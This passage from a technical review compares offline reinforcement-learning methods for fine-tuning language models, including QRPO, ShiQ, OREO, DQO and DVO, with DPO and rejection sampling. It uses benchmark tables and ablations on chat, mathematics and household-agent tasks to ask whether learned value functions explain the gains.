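Flet-Berliac and colleagues illustrated why the value matters with a small problem with three actions, worth 2.5, 2 and 1. Most of the fixed data came from the worst action. CoPG found the optimal policy, while an ordinary policy gradient without a baseline ended up worse than the starting policy. Subtracting the current policy's exact average reward as the baseline helped, but training still converged to the wrong policy.

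The language-model experiment with CoPG used summaries of Reddit posts, not chat. It trained Llama 2 7B and compared CoPG with DPO and IPO, a related preference method. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites faster convergence than DPO as one reason for adopting CoPG, but that does not necessarily mean a better final policy.

#### QRPO

Matrenok and colleagues compute V* exactly by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's score with its quantile, which is the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The optimal value is then the same known number everywhere:

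V* = β ln[β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

At β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.77, so QRPO trains the policy to make a response more likely only if it beats about 77% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.003 the threshold is about 98%. If rewards were quantiles, KTO's assumption that all prompts share one value would be correct.

Estimating V* from samples, as A*-PO does for mathematics, can fail badly with chat scores. The formula averages exp(r/β), and chat scores, unlike rewards of 0 or 1, can have a tail of extremely rare high values that dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1.

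QRPO still requires estimating the quantiles, and its objective differs from DRO's. A quantile gives a response's rank but not how much higher it scores than the others. QRPO's optimal policy behaves roughly like sampling 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, or 11 responses at β = 0.1.

#### ShiQ

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, compute the value from the policy's own logits, as TBRM does. Richemond is a co-author. Writing V_ref for the reference policy's version of TBRM's V_θ, and ℓ_i again for β times the log ratio at token i, ShiQ minimises

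Σ_t (r(x, y) − Σ_{i≥t} ℓ_i − β[V_θ(s_t) − V_ref(s_t)])²

This is the error that OREO uses to train its value network, with β[V_θ − V_ref] in place of the network's output. Subtracting V_ref makes every value zero at the start of training. If all the rewards were zero, the loss would then be zero too, and training would correctly leave the policy unchanged. Without the subtraction, ShiQ did worse on chat data.

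### Results against DPO

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO is a preference method that adjusts for response length. REBEL, in the form they used, has a loss equivalent to CoPG's. They trained 225 models per method, varying the learning rate, β and the source of the responses, and chose the best settings on a validation set. One reward model supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and the rankings for DPO and SimPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long responses.

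| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO was clearly ahead of DPO on Llama, but on Mistral it led by 2.3 points on one dataset and tied on the other. Without the length adjustment, DPO led on Mistral by two to three points, within the margin of error. A policy trained on single scored responses, without a value network, can therefore do at least as well as DPO, though the size of the benefit depends on the model.

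Using full scores doesn't seem to explain the advantage by itself, since REBEL also used them and never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points. On Magpie-Air, QRPO compared each training response with just one response from the reference policy, so its quantile could only be 0 or 1. That label is as coarse as KTO's in the DRO experiment, but it comes from comparing responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses across different prompts may therefore have hurt KTO more than its coarse labels did.

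Matrenok and colleagues found that Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with DPO and SimPO, which use only preferences, implicitly favoured longer responses. Models trained with QRPO and REBEL, which use scores, showed much less of this bias. The reward model's developers had trained it to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning its scores into simple preferences loses some of that protection.

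The quality of the stored responses also mattered. Magpie-Air's responses came from a model stronger than the starting models, and most methods did best when trained on them directly. UltraFeedback's responses were weaker. Supervised training on the preferred ones lowered Llama's win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%, and most methods did best when the starting model wrote new responses to the same prompts. DRO-V's gains on UltraFeedback were measured on much smaller and older models, for which the stored responses may have been better examples.

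Clavier and colleagues got a different ranking for CoPG's loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored responses to 128 validation prompts with a learned reward model. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards, and both did better than DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO's rewards were similar to theirs, but its policy moved much further from the reference policy. REBEL's loss, which is equivalent to CoPG's, matched or trailed DPO in the QRPO experiments, so the ranking seems to depend on the model, the data and the measure of success. Clavier and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence, whereas AlpacaEval 2 measures a judge's preference.

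Experiments with ShiQ also give little support for learning values within a chat response. On the Anthropic dialogues, where each response had a single score, a version that used only the value at the prompt performed about as well as the full method.

Clavier and colleagues report that "DRO" did worse than ShiQ and CoPG on these dialogues, but their baseline minimised a variance instead of training a value network. That makes it much like DRO-P, the weaker version of DRO, so the result isn't evidence against learning a value.

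A more direct test comes from Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*. They trained several models on UltraFeedback and report that their method, RPO, consistently outperformed DRO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning. They did not include DPO. RPO estimates the value of a prompt from its stored responses y_j:

V̂(x) = β ln Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r(x, y_j)/β)

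The exact formula for V* sums over every possible response, but RPO uses only the few stored ones, which normally account for a tiny share of the total probability. Its estimate is therefore far too low. If a prompt has one stored response, the published loss trains the policy to produce that response with probability 1, however bad its score. If there are several, the loss trains the policy to divide all the probability among them, giving more to those that have high scores or are already likely under the reference policy. This makes RPO closer to weighted imitation of the dataset than to DRO without a value network, so its success is weak evidence that DRO's learned value was the problem.

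## Does it beat DPO and rejection sampling on reasoning and agent tasks?

OREO and DQO nearly always beat DPO and rejection sampling in their developers' experiments, usually by one to three percentage points in mathematics and by more in parts of a household simulation. Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison than chat because a program checks the answers and every method can train on the same sampled solutions with the same labels. The result can still depend on which solutions each method receives and how carefully the developers tune each method.

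### OREO in mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested OREO in December 2024 on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They first fine-tuned their smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the worked solutions in the two training sets. Their larger model, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, already had supervised training on 776,000 examples. Each model wrote solutions to about 15,000 training problems, and a correct final answer earned a reward of 1.

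| Accuracy | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% |

OREO scored 2.0 to 2.4 points higher in every column than rejection sampling, the next-best method, which tied with DPO in the last column. DPO brought little improvement and slightly lowered the 7B model's score on GSM8K.

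The 7B comparison puts rejection sampling at a disadvantage. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Wang and colleagues kept at most four correct and four wrong ones. They also kept no more correct solutions than wrong ones, except that they always kept at least one correct solution if there was one. This balance suits a method that learns from failures, but it discards correct solutions that rejection sampling could use. For example, a problem with 13 correct solutions and 3 wrong ones would supply only 3 of the 13. Rejection sampling also made only one pass over its data, while OREO made two.

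In the 1.5B experiment, the model wrote ten solutions per problem with no cap on the correct ones, and both methods made one pass over the data with the same learning rate. OREO's lead was about the same size, so the cap probably doesn't explain much of it.

DPO trained on at most 6 pairs per problem for the 1.5B model and 10 for the 7B model. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong solution, so DPO could not use problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. Its learning rate was a tenth of OREO's, which is not necessarily unfair because the two losses have different scales.

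KTO's learning rate is more questionable. It was a tenth of DPO's at 1.5B and a fifth at 7B, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate two to ten times DPO's. Wang and colleagues don't report a search over learning rates for any method, so the KTO row is weak evidence of what KTO could achieve.

### DQO and its changing runner-up

Ji and colleagues compared DQO with the same methods on different models. In the February 2025 revision of their paper, they trained one model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B-it, on GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned another, a derivative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 4,096 long solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and then trained it on about 8,900 olympiad-level problems. Each model generated 20 solutions per training problem.

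The table shows accuracy first with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then with random sampling. AIME24, a hard high-school competition, has only a sampled score, averaged over 30 attempts per problem. The table omits DRO, which also learns a value function.

| Method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen derivative, GSM8K | Qwen derivative, MATH | Qwen derivative, AIME24 |
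|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7 / 37.9 | 17.0 / 16.1 | 76.6 / 69.3 | 58.6 / 48.8 | 14.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.5 / 46.1 | 21.6 / 18.8 | – | – | – |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6 / 53.2 | 21.7 / 20.8 | 82.0 / 81.1 | 71.4 / 66.1 | 23.1 |
| DPO | 63.5 / 62.8 | 23.2 / 23.4 | 82.0 / 72.0 | 68.2 / 53.1 | 17.4 |
| KTO | 50.5 / 49.3 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 78.6 / 69.5 | 61.3 / 49.7 | 15.6 |
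| DQO | 64.5 / 64.0 | 24.9 / 24.8 | 83.0 / 82.0 | 74.2 / 67.3 | 25.3 |

DQO scored highest in every column, 0.9 to 2.8 points ahead of the best of these rivals. The runner-up depended on the model. DPO beat rejection sampling by about ten points on GSM8K with Gemma, but with the Qwen derivative, rejection sampling beat DPO by 3 to 13 points on MATH and by nearly 6 on AIME24.

The balance of correct and incorrect samples can't explain the reversal by itself. DPO might do better where correct solutions are scarce, since it can also learn from wrong ones. Going by the sizes of the training sets, Gemma's samples were 31% correct on GSM8K and 19% correct on MATH. The Qwen derivative's were 25% correct, between those two figures, yet rejection sampling won there. A third model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, got about 63% of its samples right on both datasets, and DPO led rejection sampling by about one point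 with greedy decoding.

The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy is a better clue. The Qwen derivative started with a gap of about ten points on MATH, so when sampling, it often failed on problems it could solve with greedy decoding. Rejection sampling cut the gap to 5 points, while DPO widened it to 15. With greedy decoding, the two methods tied on GSM8K and were only three points apart on MATH. Most of rejection sampling's advantage therefore came from making the model more consistent, which also helps on AIME24, where scores are averaged over samples. Gemma started with a gap of less than two points, so it had less to gain from consistency.

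The Qwen derivative may have been inconsistent because it had been trained on only 4,096 examples of its long style of reasoning. Rejection sampling added about 44,500 more, all correct. Ji and colleagues did not test this explanation.

On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DQO's results were closer to those of the other methods. Again excluding DRO, the closest method with greedy decoding was KTO, which scored 1.6 points lower than DQO on GSM8K and 0.3 lower on MATH. With sampling, DPO scored higher than DQO on GSM8K, 85.7% to 85.1%.

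#### Tuning and training time

Ji and colleagues gave DPO enough pairs to include at least as many responses as DQO received. For Gemma on MATH, DPO trained on about 93,000 pairs, DQO on 150,000 single responses, and rejection sampling on the 28,000 of those responses that were correct.

Tuning was less even. For DQO, Ji and colleagues tried 30 combinations of β and two learning rates, and also chose the best checkpoint from up to five passes over the data. They tried 12 combinations of learning rate and number of passes for rejection sampling, and six settings with a single pass for DPO. On Gemma, DPO did best with the smallest learning rate and the larger of the two β values tested, so a better setting may lie outside the range. They didn't tune KTO separately but used DPO's settings, which again conflicts with the advice to use a higher learning rate.

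DQO's most practical advantage may be that it did well on both Gemma and the Qwen derivative, while DPO and rejection sampling each did badly on one of them. But a developer could run both of those methods and keep the better model. On eight A100 GPUs, training Gemma took about one hour with rejection sampling, four with DPO and eight with DQO. Training the Qwen derivative took about one hour with rejection sampling, eight with DPO and twelve with DQO. Running both alternatives therefore took less time than running DQO once, but the better of their two models was one to three points less accurate than DQO's.

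### Tests by other groups

Few researchers have rerun OREO or DQO. Wang and colleagues reimplemented DQO before its February 2025 revision, because its code was not public, and trained it on the same 1.5B model and data as OREO. DQO scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH. That is slightly better than DPO on both tests but 0.9 points below rejection sampling on MATH, so DQO's lead over rejection sampling did not carry over to this setting. However, Wang and colleagues are a competing group and don't describe how they tuned DQO, so it may be able to score higher.

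*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares a broad range of offline methods, but not OREO or DQO. The closest substitute is A*-PO, run on fixed data instead of fresh responses. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

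| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.8% | 45.7% | 29.0% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| KTO | 46.2% | 46.4% | 29.3% |
| Offline A*-PO | 44.8% | 46.0% | 29.6% |
| Off-RL | 46.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| FPA | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

Offline A*-PO trailed DPO by three points on Qwen3-4B and was within half a point on the other two models. It never beat Off-RL, a policy-gradient method without a value function. Off-RL gives correct solutions a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and weights each update by the solution's length-adjusted probability under the current policy. Regressing on a value is therefore not enough to beat preference methods on fixed data. OREO and DQO might still do better than offline A*-PO, because they also learn values for partial solutions.

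Oh and colleagues also suggest why DPO can struggle in mathematics. Correct and wrong solutions to the same problem share many steps, so making the wrong one less likely also makes some useful steps less likely. They found that the updates from preferred and rejected responses oppose each other much more strongly on MATH than on film reviews or chat. On MATH, the rejected solutions also had larger gradients than the preferred ones.

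The paper's method, FPA, weakens the updates from wrong solutions without estimating a value. It predicts a future policy by extrapolating the change from the reference policy to the current one, then weights each update by the probability that the predicted policy gives to the solution. A wrong solution that is becoming less likely therefore loses influence early, before training has suppressed too many of the steps it shares with correct ones. FPA had the highest average on all three models, so a method can learn from failures better than DPO does without a value estimate.

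### Estimating the values before training the policy

OREO and DQO train the policy and value network together, so early errors in one can cause errors in the other. Two related methods avoid this by fixing the values before training the policy.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, get their values from Monte Carlo tree search. For each problem, the search extends promising partial solutions step by step, for up to 80 iterations. The value V̂ of a partial solution is the average outcome of the attempts that pass through it. Direct Value Optimization (DVO) then trains only the policy, on the error in the soft Bellman equation for each reasoning step:

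(β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) − [r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)])²

Here an action a_t is a whole step of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds, with 10,000 problems per round and four correct and four wrong solutions from each search tree. The other methods used the same trees in the first round. Step-DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of individual steps, is an especially useful control because it also gives feedback on parts of a solution. Each cell shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

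| Method | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.4 / 44.4 | 74.6 / 22.5 | 85.4 / 34.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 81.0 / 44.1 | 75.6 / 23.4 | 86.3 / 34.8 |
| DPO | 82.1 / 46.0 | 75.3 / 22.3 | 82.7 / 32.6 |
| KTO | 83.0 / 44.0 | 76.0 / 24.1 | 86.5 / 35.8 |
| Step-DPO | 82.0 / 45.7 | 76.6 / 23.3 | 87.7 / 36.7 |
| DVO | 85.2 / 47.6 | 80.6 / 26.5 | 90.7 / 40.3 |

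DVO led the best rival by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Its advantage over Step-DPO suggests that numerical values carry useful information that step-by-step preferences lose. A version of DVO that treated the whole response as one action did worse than standard DVO but still beat DPO. The benefit was much smaller on four tests of commonsense and science questions. DVO led by less than one point on three of them and trailed Step-DPO by 0.3 points on the other.

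DVO improved the starting DeepSeekMath model by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH, slightly more than OREO's gains of 3.0 and 2.4 on the same model. The experiments used different problems and numbers of rounds, so we can't tell from them which method is better. But DVO's results show that gains of this size are possible without training a value network alongside the policy. Zhang and colleagues also tried a value network that they trained beforehand and then froze, and it did worse than tree search.

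The other method, Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, uses such a pretrained network. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, trained the network to predict how often the starting model would finish a partial solution correctly. They then sampled several possible next steps and computed the advantage of each, which is its predicted success rate minus the average for the alternatives. They trained the policy so that its log ratio, log(π/π_ref), would match this advantage divided by β.

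The values in both methods describe roughly what the model achieves now, not V*, which is what it could achieve after training. In the problem with two possible opening tokens, A and B, the reference policy chooses each half the time and succeeds 40% of the time after A and 10% after B, so their advantages are +0.15 and −0.15. At β = 0.01, one of the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the targets for the log ratios are +15 and −15. No policy can reach +15, since even raising A from 50% to 100% gives a log ratio of only 0.69. The best fit is to open with A virtually every time, whereas the optimal policy would choose A only 80% of the time, because it could nearly always succeed after B as well. Liu and colleagues prove that their target still improves on the reference policy if the advantages are exact and training covers every possible step.

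Their experiments show improvement over the starting models but don't test DPO or rejection sampling. Accuracy on MATH rose for all seven models. For example, it rose from 49.4% to 53.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 83.4% to 84.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Results on other tests were mixed. Llama's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics questions, but rose by 9.2 points on MBPP+, a programming benchmark.

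Some of the gains may have come from the value networks. For mathematics, Liu and colleagues built all of them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was much stronger than most of the models they were training. Generating the data also took a lot of computation. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, kept six per problem, and completed each of those 16 times from every step. With ten steps per solution, that would be about 7 million completions. OREO needed 10 or 16 solutions per problem.

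### Household tasks

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation in which an agent does household tasks through commands such as "go to desk 1". Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned MiniCPM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 3,119 expert demonstrations with written reasoning. The agent then attempted each training task five times, earning a reward of 1 for success. The test had 140 tasks in environments seen during training and 134 in unseen ones, with a limit of 40 steps per task.

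| Success rate | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 79.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| OREO | 80.7% | 79.1% |

OREO beat DPO by nearly ten points in unseen environments, but it beat rejection sampling by only two tasks out of 140 in seen ones. Wang and colleagues attribute OREO's better generalisation to learning from failed attempts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also learns from failures and barely improved in either setting.

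OREO was trained for three passes over the data, while DPO and rejection sampling were trained for one. DPO also used at most five preference pairs per task. More training might have improved the results of DPO or rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues did not test KTO in this comparison.

Agents trained online have since scored higher. *SERO* (2026) reports that two existing agent methods, GraphGPO and HGPO, solved 91% to 92% of seen tasks and 87% to 88% of unseen ones with 1.5-billion-parameter models. *BLPO* (2026) reports lower scores for standard online methods, with a small Qwen2.5 model solving 73% of seen tasks with GRPO and 54% with PPO. These agents started from different models than OREO's, so the scores don't show which algorithm is better, but 79% is no longer a high score on ALFWorld, even for a small model.

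### When the next state is random

OREO and DQO assume that the current state and action determine the next state, which may not be true in ALFWorld. When a model writes a solution, the next state is the current text plus the new token. In ALFWorld's simulated household, the next state also includes the environment's reply. An agent that has read only the text so far can't know what a closed drawer contains, so the reply it gets on opening the drawer is random from its point of view.

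With random transitions, the soft Bellman equation contains an average over possible next states:

β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r_t + E[V*(s_{t+1})] − V*(s_t)

The version behind OREO and DQO replaces this average with the value of the one state that followed. Suppose V* is 0.5 before the agent opens a drawer. Afterwards it is 1 if the drawer holds the missing key and 0.2 if it doesn't, with equal chances. The average is 0.6, so the right-hand side should be 0.1. A recorded attempt gives 0.5 if the key was there and −0.3 if it wasn't. Opening the drawer has only one probability, which can't fit both numbers. Even the optimal policy and value therefore leave some error, so the proof that only they bring the loss to zero no longer applies.

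Luck affects OREO's token-level loss less than it affects a response-level loss. Because of the stop-gradient, each action's probability depends only on the error from that action onward. If the data contained many attempts through the same state, good and bad luck would average out (ignoring the small extra term L_reg). A response-level loss also credits actions with luck that came before them, so when the agent finds the key by chance, everything it does afterwards becomes more likely. On fixed data this creates a bias, much as a wrong value for V does.

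DPO has a similar weakness. Comparing two attempts at the same task cancels V* at the start, but not the difference in their luck. This may help explain why OREO beat DPO by so much in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues tested response-level OREO only in mathematics, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

Ji and colleagues suggest in a footnote that samples can replace the average when transitions are random. But with five attempts per task, the same long history will rarely occur more than once or twice, so the value network has to average over similar histories instead of identical ones.

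Random transitions can also leave the dataset with too few examples of what the optimal policy would do. In ordinary text generation, if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to produce a given response. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Andrew Liu, 2026) shows that no such limit holds when the next state is random.

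A simplified version of his example is a long row of drawers, each with a 50% chance of holding a prize worth 1. At every drawer, the agent either opens it or gives up, and the reference policy does each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy opens each drawer with probability 67%. This makes it about 19 times as likely as the reference policy to open ten empty drawers, and about 350 times as likely to open twenty. With deterministic transitions, the ratio could not exceed 2.72. The ratio grows here because each new drawer offers another chance of the same prize, so it is worth opening even after many empty ones. The optimal policy must be able to continue these long searches, but data from the reference policy will contain very few of them.

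The data do not become useless. Andrew Liu proves that if the optimal policy produces some set of outcomes with probability p, the reference policy produces it with probability at least

exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

where H is the effective number of steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. This lower bound can be tiny. At β = H, outcomes that the optimal policy produces 10% of the time might appear in only about six out of a billion attempts by the reference policy. He also constructs cases in which the need for data really does grow faster than it would with a well-chosen dataset, though with his constants the extra cost becomes large only at extremely high accuracy. His results concern small, fully enumerated problems and a different algorithm, so they don't predict how OREO will do in a particular household. They do mean that guarantees derived for text generation don't automatically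 carry over to agents.

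## Is the learned value the cause of the gains?

OREO and DQO usually beat DPO and rejection sampling in mathematics by one to three points, but the value network was never the only difference between the methods. Ablations are a better test because they retrain a method with one part changed or removed. The ablations of DRO, OREO and DQO suggest that the learned value helps, but often no more than other details, such as how much weight the loss gives each stored response. TBRM and OAPL get good results from value regression without a separate network.

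### One value for all prompts, or one for each

Richemond and colleagues varied two features of DRO-V on their 770-million-parameter model. The policy and the value either had separate networks or shared one. In the shared network, the policy's logits served as the value output. The value either differed between prompts or was a single number for the whole batch. These runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of 40,000. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

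| | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Value differs between prompts | 76.6% | 55.5% |
| One value per batch | 72.1% | 57.6% |

Sharing one network between DRO-V's policy and value had the largest effect, lowering performance by 21 points when the value differed between prompts. This shows that learning the policy and learning the value interfered with each other when they used the same parameters. It doesn't show that a value is useful, because the shared versions had one too. The interference may be specific to DRO-V's design, since TBRM also shares parameters, computing its value from the policy's logits.

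The left-hand column tests the value more directly. Letting it differ between prompts added 4.5 points, and that version won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for using one value per batch, yet DRO-V with the same simplification reached 72.1%, while KTO's best result was 67.5%, from a run with up to four times as many steps. Prompt-specific values therefore seem to explain only about half of DRO-V's nine-point lead over KTO. The full reward scores, which KTO did not use, may explain some of the rest.

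The benefit of a learned value should depend on how much the optimal value varies between prompts. Richemond and colleagues show that a single value would be enough if every prompt had the same optimal value. Mathematics problems range from trivial to nearly impossible for a given model, so using a single value would probably do more harm in mathematics than in chat.

The value network's learning rate had little effect on the win rate. With the policy's learning rate held constant, increasing the value network's rate 50-fold raised the win rate from 76.8% to 79.1%.

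### Values within a response

Wang and colleagues compared the token-level, step-level and response-level versions of OREO on mathematics with 1.5-billion-parameter models. All three train a value network, so the comparison tests how finely the policy's loss should use its values. Compared with the token-level version, the response-level version did worse and the step-level version did about as well, with a slightly better result on GSM8K.

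Values for partial solutions therefore seem to help, but a separate value for every token may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network's errors at individual tokens add noise to the policy's training. The gap between the token-level and response-level versions is a little uncertain, because the response-level version did best with the strongest of the three extra KL penalties tested, and an even stronger one might have improved it further.

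#### DQO against DRO

Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison on more models, testing DQO against DRO, which learns only one value per prompt. They trained both methods on the same responses and searched the same ranges of β and learning rates. Each cell gives accuracy with greedy decoding, then with sampling, except for AIME24, which has only a sampled score.

| Model and test | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|
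| Gemma, GSM8K | 62.9 / 63.0 | 64.5 / 64.0 |
| Gemma, MATH | 24.6 / 24.1 | 24.9 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 86.7 / 82.6 | 88.0 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, MATH | 58.5 / 54.1 | 59.1 / 56.2 |
| Qwen derivative, GSM8K | 79.9 / 72.6 | 83.0 / 82.0 |
| Qwen derivative, MATH | 66.9 / 55.4 | 74.2 / 67.3 |
| Qwen derivative, AIME24 | 17.0 | 25.3 |

A value network is not enough by itself to produce the gains. DRO also has one, and it nearly matched DQO on Gemma but fell far behind on the Qwen derivative. With greedy decoding on that model, DRO also scored lower than DPO, by 1.2 points on MATH and 2.1 on GSM8K, though it scored slightly higher with sampling. Rejection sampling, which uses no value network, beat DRO on every test of the Qwen derivative.

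The gap may have varied so much because the Qwen derivative wrote much longer solutions than Gemma. A single outcome gives less information about each token of a long solution, so token-level values should help more when solutions are long. But DQO also differs from DRO in its importance weights, which could have had a similar effect.

#### The importance weights

DQO's importance weights make a stored response count for more if the current policy has become more likely to produce it. When Ji and colleagues removed these weights from the value network's loss in a test on Gemma, results on GSM8K barely changed, but greedy accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 22.3%.

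Removing the importance weights from the policy's loss lowered accuracy more. On GSM8K it fell from 64.5% to 58.7% or 56.0%, depending on whether the value network's loss kept its weights, and on MATH it fell to 22.0% or 20.8%. All four reduced scores are below DRO's. DRO as published has no importance weights, so if Ji and colleagues ran it in that form, token-level values without the weights did worse on Gemma than a single value per prompt. They don't mention retuning DQO for these runs, so the unweighted versions might have scored higher with retuning.

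The weights can help by shifting training towards correct solutions as the policy improves, which has little to do with values. Ji and colleagues set β to 0.03. If the reference policy solves a problem 25% of the time, the optimal policy at that setting makes wrong solutions so unlikely that their weight is practically zero, while correct solutions get the maximum weight. Late in training, DQO therefore learns mostly from correct solutions, much as rejection sampling does.

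The weights may account for part of DQO's large lead over DRO on the Qwen derivative, where rejection sampling was the strongest competing method. Ji and colleagues ran the ablation only on Gemma, so we can't tell how much of that lead came from the weights rather than from token-level values. A method could also use such weights without a value network. FPA, by Oh and colleagues, does something similar when it weakens the updates from wrong solutions that are becoming less likely.

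#### Observed outcomes or predicted values

At λ = 1, DQO's targets use the observed outcome of each response, and the value network only supplies the estimate that the loss compares with that outcome. At λ = 0.95, the targets depend mostly on the network's value predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

| Gemma | GSM8K, greedy / sampled | MATH, greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 64.5 / 64.0 | 24.9 / 24.8 |
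| λ = 0.95 | 60.2 / 59.2 | 22.6 / 22.3 |

Lowering λ to 0.95 reduced scores by more than four points on GSM8K and more than two on MATH. All four of the lower scores are also worse than those of DPO and DRO. Errors in the predicted values evidently did more harm than the noise that these values should, in principle, reduce. That noise arises because a single response can succeed or fail by luck. The value network was useful as a baseline for real outcomes, but not accurate enough to replace them.

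Ji and colleagues also gave DQO direct information about where solutions went wrong. They split each failed solution into segments and sampled 20 completions from successive starting points. They then found the longest opening that led to at least one correct completion and rewarded the steps in it. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by about half a point. On MATH, greedy accuracy rose by 0.3 points and sampled accuracy fell by 0.1.

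The gain may be this small because the value network had already learned most of this information, or because the added scores were too crude to help. An opening counted as fully correct if it led to a correct answer once in 20 attempts. The scores also gave failed solutions partial credit, which changed what the policy was learning to maximise.

#### Two value networks, different results

Details also seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues reran DQO, it scored 2.2 points below OREO on GSM8K and 3.1 points below it on MATH. These gaps are about as large as OREO's lead over rejection sampling, even though DQO and OREO have nearly identical losses when λ = 1.

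The difference must come from something other than having a value network, such as DQO's importance weights, OREO's extra KL penalty, or tuning. Wang and colleagues don't report a run of OREO without the extra KL penalty.

Training the same policy with an estimate of each problem's V* in place of the network's output would show what the network adds. The training sets for OREO and DQO contained 8 to 20 responses to most problems, enough to compute this estimate with A\*-PO's formula. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report such a run. Oh and colleagues' offline version of A\*-PO comes closest, but they did not run OREO or DQO for comparison.

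### How accurate the value needs to be

A\*-PO has no value network, so its ablations can test the effect of the value's accuracy without the complication of a second trained model. Brantley and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH and varied N, the number of reference responses used to estimate V* for each prompt, from 1 to 32. As N rose, the regression error fell and the training reward increased almost monotonically. Accuracy on MATH500 also rose, but levelled off at about N = 8.

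Brantley and colleagues suggest that this plateau occurs because eight samples are enough to estimate the level that training can reach. They base this on the trained models' accuracy, which fell between the reference policy's Pass@4 and Pass@8.

Brantley and colleagues also varied β₁, the β used to estimate V*. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy improved steadily as β₁ fell from infinity to 1/8, the smallest value tested. The researchers warn that a smaller β₁ could make the estimate too optimistic for the policy to achieve.

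For a problem with two correct samples out of eight, the estimate is 0.25 (the mean reward) when β₁ is infinite, 0.48 at β₁ = 1/2 and 0.83 at β₁ = 1/8. But the loss itself uses β = 0.001, for which the formula gives 0.999. The estimates that worked well were therefore not close to the optimal value of the objective the loss was meant to optimise.

A fixed value estimate can work with fresh data because the value then serves mainly as a baseline, and a good baseline is close to the policy's average reward. That average starts at 0.25 in this example and rises during training, so a fixed estimate somewhat above 0.25 should work better than 0.25. On fixed data, a wrong value also biases the policy, so errors in the value might do more harm in DRO, OREO or DQO.

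Brantley and colleagues also tested the optional step of removing problems whose N samples were all wrong. At N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest MATH500 accuracy of any run in that ablation. These problems contribute little to training because their estimated value is zero, so another wrong answer has almost no effect on the policy.

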